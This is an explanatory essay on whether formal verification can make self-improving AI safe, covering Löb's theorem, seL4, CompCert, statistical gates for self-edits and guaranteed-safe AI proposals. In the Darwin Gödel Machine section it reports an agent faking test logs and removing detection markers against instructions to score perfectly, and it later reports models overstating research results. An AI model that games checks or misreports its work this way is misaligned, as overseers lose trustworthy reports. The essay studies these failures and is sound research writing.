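In 2017, Stanford researchers verified properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 weights. Newer verifiers have handled image classifiers with over 100 million weights, but only for very small changes to the image. The largest language models whose sizes are public have about a trillion weights or more, thousands of times as many as those classifiers.

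Faster verifiers would not solve the whole problem, because robustness to small changes is the wrong property to prove about a language model. Adding the word "not" to an instruction is a small change that should change the answer. A proof of robustness around one input also covers only the inputs close to it. The aircraft networks were easier to specify because they took five physical quantities as inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Engineers could name a range of these values and state which advice would be wrong within it.

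A fault is also usually harder to fix in a network than in xv6. The xv6 researchers could correct the faulty lines and prove the kernel again. A developer who finds that a model lacks the property to be proved usually has no equivalent lines to correct, and training the model further may change its behaviour elsewhere.

### The missing description

A model's weights correspond to seL4's C code. They define exactly what the model computes but are far too detailed to reason about directly. seL4's developers had also proved that the code matched a simpler, abstract specification, which is why they could prove integrity with so little effort. For an AI, a comparable description might identify the model's goals and how it chooses actions. A useful theorem could then be about that description, if someone had shown that the weights followed it.

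Some interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, hoped to find complete descriptions of this kind. Two leading teams have since turned to more immediate work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team would concentrate more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

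Lindsey gives several reasons. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and meanwhile models have misbehaved in ways that Anthropic needs to investigate now. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

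The change of priorities means that these teams are unlikely to supply a full description soon. It doesn't prove that one is impossible, since the team had urgent reasons to work on other things. Translations into text are a poor substitute in a proof. A sentence such as "the model is considering whether this is a test" may be accurate and very useful to an investigator, but it has no exact mathematical relation to the weights, so no theorem about the weights follows from it.

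The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to reason about a model's weights without a complete proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes the plan, which is to use the weights and a description of the inputs the model will receive to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, even if it has never misbehaved in a test. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

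ARC calls its estimates "mechanistic", a term it has not yet defined precisely. The main rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The researcher illustrates this with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 0.2, on the assumption that the remaining numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimate might instead rest on the assumptions that both scores are equally common and that one number's score is no guide to another's. The 100 checked numbers then contribute a total of 20, and the rest are expected to cancel out, which gives 20/2^30, or about 0.00000002.

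The same rule would prevent a developer from concluding that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests. But a mechanistic estimate also depends on assumptions, and it can be badly wrong if they are false. ARC believes that whenever such an estimate fails, some structure in the system must explain the error, and that researchers could use this structure to correct the estimate. If this worked, it might satisfy the defender of the early argument who accepted a tiny risk per step from any source, as long as its assumptions were true.

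So far ARC has an algorithm for a simple type of network whose inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. It estimates the network's mean output more efficiently than sampling does, on average over random weights. But training gives weights a structure that random ones lack, and the researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". ARC has also only begun to study real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, and has not worked out which behaviour its methods should reward.

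There may also be a limit to what anyone can learn from finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody could feasibly learn more from reading it than from running it. If a model's weights were scrambled in this way, inspecting them would be no better than testing the model. ARC therefore wants to watch the training process and record each structure as it forms. Developers of a self-improving AI would have to repeat this for every successor with new weights, starting before that successor was finished.

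## Proofs about systems that change themselves

A proof about a program applies only to the version it was written for. After a programmer edits a line, nobody knows whether the proof still holds until someone checks it. Critics of the early argument therefore list a fixed design among the conditions for proof, and a self-improving AI doesn't have one. But industrial software changes too, and engineers who prove it correct have had to find ways to keep their proofs up to date.

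### Keeping a proof current

The simplest way to check that a proof still holds after a system changes is to run it again. Amazon's engineers reported in 2018 that they had made proofs part of the automatic checks on every change to s2n, the company's library for encrypted connections. If an edit is harmless, the old proof often still passes. If the proof fails, somebody has to repair the code or the proof.

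Klein's team kept seL4's proof current while the kernel's requirements, design and code changed over almost a decade, according to a paper he discussed with MIRI. The team's figures from 2009 show how much the effort can vary. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. Support for the memory tables of ARM processors took one and a half to two person-years to prove. Adding single-use permissions for replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke conditions that the rest of the kernel relied on, and the team had to prove the revised conditions for the whole kernel.

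The work an update requires therefore depends less on the size of the edit than on how many other parts rely on what it changes. An AI that rewrote the part of itself that judges rewrites would be making a change that requires a lot of work. However, the seL4 team found that they no longer had to fix coding errors in the proved parts, which is a common reason for changing code.

### How regulators treat systems that learn

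Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have mostly dealt with change by preventing it or approving it beforehand. At first, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly authorised "locked" machine-learning programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A maker that wanted to significantly retrain one had to apply again.

Since a 2022 change in the law, makers can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a separate set of scans. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can carry out those changes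 without another application. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically, but the device must keep its intended use.

Aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and do not change afterwards. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that has already learned from AI that keeps learning in service, and treats the latter as the harder case.

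Both approaches require a person or a fixed test outside the changing system that can reject a new version, but neither requires a theorem. An FDA plan also requires the maker to know in advance what kinds of changes will be made, whereas people want a self-improving AI partly because it might find improvements they hadn't thought of.

### One theorem for every program

CompCert, the C compiler whose proof AI agents moved to Lean in 2026, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that people prove things only about fixed objects. It takes programs as input, and its main theorem covers every one of them. The theorem is that if CompCert translates a C program without reporting an error, and the C language gives that program a definite meaning, then the machine code does only what the original program allows.

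Xavier Leroy and his colleagues only had to prove once that their compiler translates programs faithfully. The proof covers programs that nobody had written at the time, so users don't have to prove anything about the translation of their own code. Like the guarantee that Yudkowsky wanted for self-rewrites, the theorem states that something important survives a change of code. It also has the same limitation, because a faithful translation preserves any flaws in the original program.

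Random tests found no wrong translations in the proved part of CompCert. They did find some in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not then cover. They also showed that CompCert sometimes produced an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing below −32,768. The proof missed this error because its model of the processor left out the limit. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction.

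Until recently, a critic could fairly object that CompCert itself was fixed and only its input varied. But after the move to Lean, an agent built 106 proved variants of the compiler in a day. People or AIs can therefore re-prove a program after each change, if the statement to be proved stays the same and they can work quickly enough. An AI still lacks an exact definition of what must stay the same, which CompCert has because the C language and the processor both have mathematical descriptions.

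### Outputs that carry their own certificates

Another method checks each answer a program gives instead of proving anything about the program itself. The program supplies a certificate with each answer, and a small checker confirms that the certificate is valid. For example, discovering that 4,294,967,297 is not a prime number takes some effort, but anyone given the factors 641 and 6,700,417 can confirm it by multiplying them. It doesn't matter how the factors were found, or whether the finder is usually reliable.

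CompCert uses this method for one of its hardest steps, deciding which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots. An unproved program makes the choice, and a proved checker rejects it if two values needed at the same time would share a slot. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to code from untrusted sources. The supplier must include a proof that the program reads and writes only permitted memory, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Certificates can be very large. In 2016 three mathematicians settled a problem about Pythagorean triples with a computer-generated proof of about 200 terabytes, which another program checked.

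Certificates suit a self-improving AI better than a single large proof does, because they allow everything except the checker to change. The AI could replace its code and weights repeatedly, and the checker would still refuse any action without a valid certificate. But the method works only for properties that a certificate can establish, and only while the AI cannot alter or bypass the checker. It also requires a permanent checker, whereas the early argument was about an AI that might rewrite any part of itself.

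### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, its initial software has two parts, a problem solver that works on the current task and a proof searcher that looks for worthwhile rewrites. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software and the known properties of its environment, and with a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each possible future. The searcher may propose a rewrite of any part of the software, including itself, but the machine carries out the rewrite only after proving a "target theorem" about it.

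The target theorem states that switching to a rewrite now has a higher expected value than letting the search continue, including whatever the search might find later. Proving only that the rewrite beats the present program isn't enough. Suppose a machine with 100 hours left solves 60 problems an hour, and it finds a rewrite that takes 10 hours to install and then solves 120 an hour. The machine would solve 6,000 problems without the rewrite and 10,800 with it. But if one more hour of searching would reveal a rewrite that solves 180 an hour and takes equally long to install, waiting would raise the total to 16,080. Any rewrite for which the machine proves the target theorem is optimal given the axioms and the utility function, so the machine can't get stuck with a change that looked good only in the short run.

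This is very hard to prove. Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with methods that search all possible programs up to some size, which are optimal in theory but not computationally feasible. He also cites researchers who thought self-programming had to proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness were intractable. Yudkowsky made a different objection in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, calling Schmidhuber's criterion for swapping one program for another "underspecified".

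### The Löbian obstacle

The Löbian obstacle would remain even if an AI could search for proofs without limit. Suppose an AI acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It must first prove that building the successor is safe.

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
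2. The AI cannot go through all the proofs that the successor will find. If it could, it would hardly need the successor.
3. It therefore needs a general principle: whenever T proves that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
4. The AI can use this principle only if T proves it.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then T also proves P. This holds for any T that includes basic arithmetic and can therefore describe its own proofs. So T can prove the principle for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. If T proved the principle for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. T therefore can't safely adopt the principle as a general rule by proving it, even though the principle looks harmless and people who trust T already believe it.

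Löb's proof uses a statement L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P". A method of Gödel's makes it possible to write L in the language of arithmetic. Assume that T proves "if P is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then T can also prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic.
2. L states that P follows from this, so P is provable too.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
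4. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if L is provable, then P".
5. But that is L, so T has now proved L.
6. T can therefore prove that L is provable, and by step 4 it proves P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

The obstacle is a limit on what the AI can prove. Even if the axioms are sound and the successor is safe, the AI would be unable to approve it by this route. An AI that insisted on proof would refuse good changes. It could instead adopt a looser standard for approving successors, but the early argument was meant to rule out loose standards.

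### Partial escapes

One way around this problem is for each AI to trust only successors with weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T together with the statement that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same statement about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. The process stops after 100 generations, and each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the purpose was to build better systems.

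Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed technical ways to avoid this countdown, such as an endless sequence of systems in which each trusts the next. They wrote in their abstract, reproduced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, that this only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of "if it is provable, it is true" in HOL4, a proof assistant. To get round Löb's theorem, they assumed the existence of a certain extremely large infinite set, which the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove. For systems that replace themselves repeatedly, they needed an infinite series of such assumptions.

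An AI could also avoid the problem by using certificates again, keeping the original checker and having it examine every proof that a successor offers. Because the checker sees each proof, it never has to believe in general that provable things are true. Yudkowsky pointed out that separating the part that suggests from the part that verifies doesn't extend to an AI that reasons with probabilities. A theorem stays proved whatever the AI learns later, but new evidence may show tomorrow that an action judged 99% likely to be safe today is only 10% likely to be safe.

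Löb's theorem is less of an obstacle for realistic AIs, which have to reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems to show that it would. The paper counts an agent as trusting its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self when given the chance.

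Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses its entire plan for every situation at once, and its reward is assumed to depend only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. The two plans are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one with self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already planned everything makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

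A more interesting theorem covers agents that decide one step at a time and don't know what they will choose later. It needs five assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes only a single response in a single situation. Another is that the agent can estimate the value of its future best choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They write that such theorems are still a long way from yielding significant practical advice.

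The result also doesn't address the danger that worried Yudkowsky most in the early argument, that an AI would damage its goals by mistake, because in this formalism every self-modification does exactly what the agent intends. And the theorems show only that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so.

### Whether real systems would meet the obstacle

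Steinhardt, who proposed the martingale, doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. He pointed out that an AI can choose successors that are easy to reason about. It might group the possible states of the world into a finite number of classes, work out which class can lead to which, and have a standard tool check every path. Program analysts do this successfully with quite complex software, even though no method works for all programs. The AI would reject some safe changes because it couldn't prove them safe, but Steinhardt didn't think that would restrict it much. He had seen no example of the obstacle in his own experience with verification, and he thought MIRI should have produced one.

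Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started by requiring a proof for each change. The difficulty arose when the first AI had to approve a successor that would design another, and so on, and it had nothing to do with programs being too complicated to analyse. Nobody could examine the millionth version in detail, because a much cleverer version would have built it on principles that the first didn't understand. One could only argue that it must be safe because its predecessor built only safe successors, having itself come from a predecessor that did the same. That argument needs the principle that provable things are true. Fallenstein pointed out that Steinhardt used this principle himself when he judged that an AI which demanded proofs would be safe, but gave the AI no way to reason likewise.

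Steinhardt and Fallenstein traced much of their disagreement to human reasoning. Both thought that people don't run into the obstacle when they reason informally. Steinhardt took this as a sign that an AI could reason in some adequate way other than formal logic. Fallenstein doubted that informal reasoning could ever give enough confidence for a long series of rewrites, and knew of no alternative to something like formal logic. Fallenstein could offer only toy models as concrete examples, because nobody could write down a real self-rewriting AI of general ability.

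Another participant suggested a test case. A robot bakes cakes in a box containing a button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any action that might press the button. The robot then becomes able to rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto, and proposes to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. The module seems to have no reason to refuse, since proving that both routines sort correctly doesn't require trusting anyone's future proofs.

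Steinhardt seems right about changes like that one, and CompCert's 106 variants support him. Somebody set the theorem in advance, and Lean checked each new proof from outside. Fallenstein's point applies when an AI replaces the part that decides which changes are acceptable, leaving no outside checker. So whether real systems face this obstacle depends on whether their designers ever let them replace that part.

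### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Builders of self-improving systems have so far avoided the obstacle by not proving anything. Zhang and colleagues explain that they dropped the proof requirement for the Darwin Gödel Machine, their self-editing coding agent, because no available axioms would settle whether a change would help. Even a seemingly useful change, such as adding a tool for running tests, may confuse the underlying language model, depending on how it was trained. They therefore tested each change on programming tasks.

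The agent learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. Besides the rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a collection of exercises in several programming languages. The changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to a different language model. The agent's score fell below its parent's at the 4th and 56th rounds on the path to the best version, so a rule that allowed only proven improvements would have blocked that path.

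The scores were uncertain. To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested most agents in the SWE-bench run on 60 tasks or fewer. An agent that solves half of all tasks will often score anywhere between 44% and 56% on a random 60. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be a lucky one. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but 30.7% on the full collection.

The agent's faked test results were more worrying than noise. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The log then became part of the agent's working record, and the agent continued as if its changes had passed.

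Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault in a separate run of 150 rounds. Their scoring program inserted markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's ordinary text showed that it was imitating a tool instead of using one. One version actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, which left the scoring program nothing to detect. The scoring code was hidden from the agent during this run, and such cheating was more common when the agent could see it.

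Reviewers caught the trick because the archive records every change. The trick shows why a checker has to be outside the part of the system that can change. A machine-checked proof would have been harder to cheat, but only if the statement being proved had covered the tools themselves and not just the markers. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving future systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

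The Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed rules for keeping and selecting agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces the edits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do. This is closer to Schmidhuber's criterion, but it still relies on measured scores.

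### Updates that need statistical evidence

Since 2025, researchers have tried requiring evidence stronger than a higher score but weaker than a proof before a system adopts a proposed change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires a statistical certificate for each change and limits the chance of error over the whole series. For example, if the designer accepts a 5% chance of adopting at least one bad change in 30 rounds, each round may carry a thirtieth of that risk.

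This is very close to what the early argument required, since the total risk doesn't grow with the number of changes. But it can make the system extremely cautious about accepting changes. For example, if each candidate is tested on 100 tasks, it would have to beat the current version by about 36 percentage points under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tried both of Wu's tests on agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflows, but not their language model. They ran each combination of three task collections and two models five times, with 30 rounds per run. One test never accepted a change, and the other accepted three in all. A "greedy" rule that accepted any candidate with a higher score improved the agents, but on average about 46% of the changes it accepted were not real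 improvements.

The paper's own method, TRUST, limits the proportion of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, rather than the chance of accepting even one. It starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each task that the candidate is no more than 10 percentage points worse than the current version. The odds are set so that the money isn't expected to grow if the candidate is at least that much worse. In the first round, with the default settings, TRUST accepts the candidate if the dollar ever grows to $100. An unacceptable candidate has at most a 1% chance of reaching that amount.

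If TRUST stakes half its money each time, the money grows by 61% when the candidate solves a task that the current version fails, and halves when the reverse happens. A tie adds about 5.6%, because it is mild evidence that the candidate isn't much worse. A change that made no difference would pass after 86 ties. Steinhardt had suggested years earlier that a martingale might keep risk from accumulating. These bets apply that idea in practice, though they track the evidence for a change and not the safety of the system.

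TRUST cut the average share of accepted changes that brought no improvement from 46% to under 3%. It missed between 79% and 89% of the real improvements, but still produced the best final scores in four of the six combinations. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much repeated use of the same test tasks inflates a candidate's score, and Gao and colleagues don't know how to determine the exact size of that effect from data.

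This is a good tradeoff for performance on ordinary tasks, but it would be a terrible one for changes that might corrupt an AI's goals, because the guarantee allows up to 30% of accepted changes to be unacceptable and any number of smaller losses. A stricter threshold would not solve this. With the same stake, 439 ties would reduce the chance of wrongly accepting a candidate to one in 20 billion. But they would show only that its average score had not fallen by 10 points, and a change that causes a catastrophe once in a million tasks would hardly affect that average.

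*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines whether a system that keeps modifying itself will still do as well on new cases as on those it learned from. Its condition for this applies to the whole set of systems that the rules for self-improvement would allow. This resembles an FDA plan, which sets limits on changes before they are made.

### What self-improvement consists of in late 2026

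Systems like these edit the software around a language model. The University of Cambridge's *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) observes that they tend to level off at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well its builders measure improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to complete 80 rounds. At that pace, the billion modifications that Yudkowsky once imagined would take about 480,000 years.

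Most self-improvement takes place inside AI companies, where people use models to build better models. Clark (2026) writes in *Automating AI Research* that developers increasingly have AI write code, write the tests for it and check it. He cites METR's estimates of the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

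Each generation of models also speeds up the work on the next. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those who used the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as users of Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot was small and tested only one task, whose result is easy to measure.

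AI does much worse when it has to supply the research idea. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models in the test had never seen this method, but they could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their results when they reported on their work. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

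AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern in two case studies. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Together, these tests cover three research problems, and models are improving quickly, so they are a poor basis for predicting how long people will be needed.

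Some of what AI already contributes resembles the edits that the early argument imagined. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that rewrote graphics-chip code used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold, making it over 15% faster than the best human versions. The new code must calculate the same thing as the old, and CompCert's developers proved that sort of statement about every program it compiles. A proof would have to allow for small rounding differences, because combining steps changes the order of the arithmetic, but engineers know how to state such limits.

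The same essay contrasts this with deeper human contributions such as Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights, which cut the training time in a public speed contest by 21%. Muon and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization change how training sets the weights, so they produce a different model, which nobody expects to behave identically to the old one. A theorem that old and new code do the same thing would therefore be false for the edits that matter most to an AI's goals, although it is available for those that matter least.

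## Stating what is to be proved

A theorem that old and new code behave identically uses the old code as the standard, so it needs no description of good behaviour. A useful theorem about newly trained weights has to state directly what every version must do or must never do. The specification gap is the difference between that formal statement and what people want, and no proof checker can detect it. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "defining the system's purpose" as a separate field of research from checking that a system works as specified.

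### Two requirements for a drone

An engineer might want to prove that a delivery drone never leaves a certain polygon on the map, or that it never harms anyone. The two requirements are about equally long in English, but the second needs far more information about the world.

| What the proof needs | "The drone never leaves this polygon" | "The drone never harms anyone" |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of failure | A position outside a list of coordinates | A definition of harm that covers injury, illness, fright and loss of privacy |
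| Facts about the drone | Its speed, braking and largest position error | The same, and what it carries and how it falls |
| Facts about the surroundings | The strongest wind | Where people, animals and vehicles are, and how they will react |
| Facts about later events | None | What people do with the parcel or with the camera's pictures |
| A comparison | None | What would have happened without the drone |

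A drone that falls on someone inside the polygon still meets the first requirement. A drone that never takes off meets both, so the specification must also require deliveries. Probably no drone that flies over people meets the second requirement, and if so, nobody can prove from true assumptions that one does. The engineer would instead have to prove that harm is very unlikely, which requires defensible probabilities for gusts, breakdowns and the movements of pedestrians.

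Klein, who led the seL4 proof, told MIRI that verification makes it more likely that engineers have built a system correctly but does not reduce randomness in the world. He thought a proof might not be worth the effort if the system's surroundings were so unpredictable that even a perfect system would succeed only half the time.

### Sixteen bugs in proved systems

People make mistakes in specifications even when they agree on what they want. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved them correct. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine fails. Fonseca's team read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

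Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the proofs. The team found none in the proved protocols, though protocol bugs are common in ordinary distributed systems, so the proofs had worked. The team then built a testing tool aimed at the places where proved code met unproved code, where most of the bugs were. It could detect 13 of the 16.

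The numbers are small and include only the bugs that one team found. But all three systems had simple purposes, such as storing a value and returning it later, and their specifications still contained errors. Nobody has as clear an idea of what an advanced AI should do.

### Friendliness and unexpected behaviour

MIRI conceded that friendliness is harder to specify than security or safety, since people are "notoriously bad at philosophy". Even correct proofs for every self-modification would not fix a mistake in the definition of friendliness.

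Klein went further and told MIRI that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, then "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". He said people would have to deal with it more like another person than like a machine.

Engineers don't always need to predict what a system will do to prove something about it. Nobody can predict a good chess program's next move, but an engineer could prove that the move will be legal, because the rules determine whether each possible move is allowed. The seL4 kernel likewise confines programs that its developers have never seen. Klein allowed that a system that does its own reasoning could be safe if engineers showed that the reasoning was sound and explored where it might lead in the situations they expected. He also pointed out that a self-driving car doesn't need to distinguish an animal from a child in the road, because it must not hit either.

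His point holds when the specification has to classify behaviour that its authors never imagined. If an AI designs a new kind of molecule or financial instrument, the specification may not cover it or may misclassify it. People want very capable AI largely because it might invent such things.

### World models and certificates

Tegmark and Omohundro responded to this difficulty by spreading the proofs over many machines. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, orders its DNA from a laboratory and releases it from drones. In their plan, the design program would release only designs it had proved safe for humans, computer chips would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a safety proof. The attack would have to get past all of these checks. Some checks are easy to specify, such as whether a program has a valid certificate.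 For others, such as whether a molecule is safe for humans, the specification gap remains in full.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, turns the idea into a general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

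The guarantee is normally a limit on a probability. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, contrasts this with ordinary testing, which samples a model's answers to a finite list of questions. He wanted a guarantee of the form

P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p for every C in I,

where I is an infinite set of plausible starting conditions and p is the risk that people have agreed to accept.

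The world model must also allow for "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. Suppose engineers know only that a dangerous gust hits between one and ten flights in 10,000, and that the drone leaves its polygon in one such gust out of a hundred. The certificate has to use the highest gust rate, so its upper limit on how often the drone leaves the polygon is 10/10,000 × 1/100, or one flight in 100,000.

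For harm, Dalrymple suggested limiting the probability that somebody suffers an injury they would have escaped if the AI had done nothing. The comparison is sensible because it avoids blaming the drone for harm it did not cause, such as a heart attack in someone below it. But by this definition, a controller that fails to prevent a blackout has harmed nobody if the blackout would have happened without it. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" would mean for an AI that is already running a power grid, so somebody would have to define it.

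### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, who used the Perseverance rover to show how little of a Mars landing the proofs covered, criticized both proposals in 2024. His main objection was that proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a set of symbols that describes the relevant parts of the world accurately enough. Makers of self-driving cars have strong reasons to develop such a description and plenty of money to spend on it, yet their models are rough approximations in which even the number of nearby road users may be uncertain.

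Dickson used DNA synthesis, one of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, to show how much progress was still needed. He argued that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated than that one.

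A perfect model would also need data about the body it was simulating. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, mapping the structure alone of a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

These examples are strong evidence against exact prediction, but a safety proof does not always need it. For example, someone could prove that a synthesis machine refuses any sequence resembling one on a list of known pathogens. The machine would reject some harmless orders and might accept a dangerous sequence unlike anything on the list. Engineers could check that the machine applied the list correctly, but biologists would have to judge how much protection the list gave.

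Another participant in the discussion showed that the problem arises even when everything involved is software. A programmer can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions. But suppose the program must never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet, perhaps through a series of innocent-looking requests. To state that requirement exactly, the programmer would have to describe every other system the program might affect.

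Dickson also asked how anyone would know that a given machine was the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. Writers on safety evidence treat checking this as a normal part of their work. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists the match between the formal description and the deployed system among the things any proof depends on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes that match one of the main tests of formal evidence in a safety case. Dickson concluded that guarantees about physical machines would require intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies were unlikely to accept.

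### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusion. He replied, as Yudkowsky had about chips, that engineers can choose designs that are easy to prove. He also thought that physics was better understood than Dickson suggested, since known laws account for everything in ordinary human experience, and engineers in each field have formal models and design rules based on those laws.

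Other participants then argued about how water freezes. One objected that physicists don't derive such facts from the basic laws alone. They choose a different approximation for each problem and use measurements to find out which one works, and he thought this gap between the laws and the predictions would defeat formal verification. Another answered that a sufficiently powerful computer could calculate the freezing point from the known laws, but added that he probably agreed about verification. The completeness of physics therefore gives Omohundro little help, because an engineer needs a model that is both accurate and simple enough to reason about, and the basic laws don't provide one.

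When somebody asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he was concentrating on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. He wanted software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and "gatekeepers" that sit between an AI and the machinery it controls and enforce coarse safety rules. An untrusted AI could submit designs with certificates for a trusted checker to verify. He accepted that nobody can prevent all physical failures, and spoke of limiting their probability and the damage they do.

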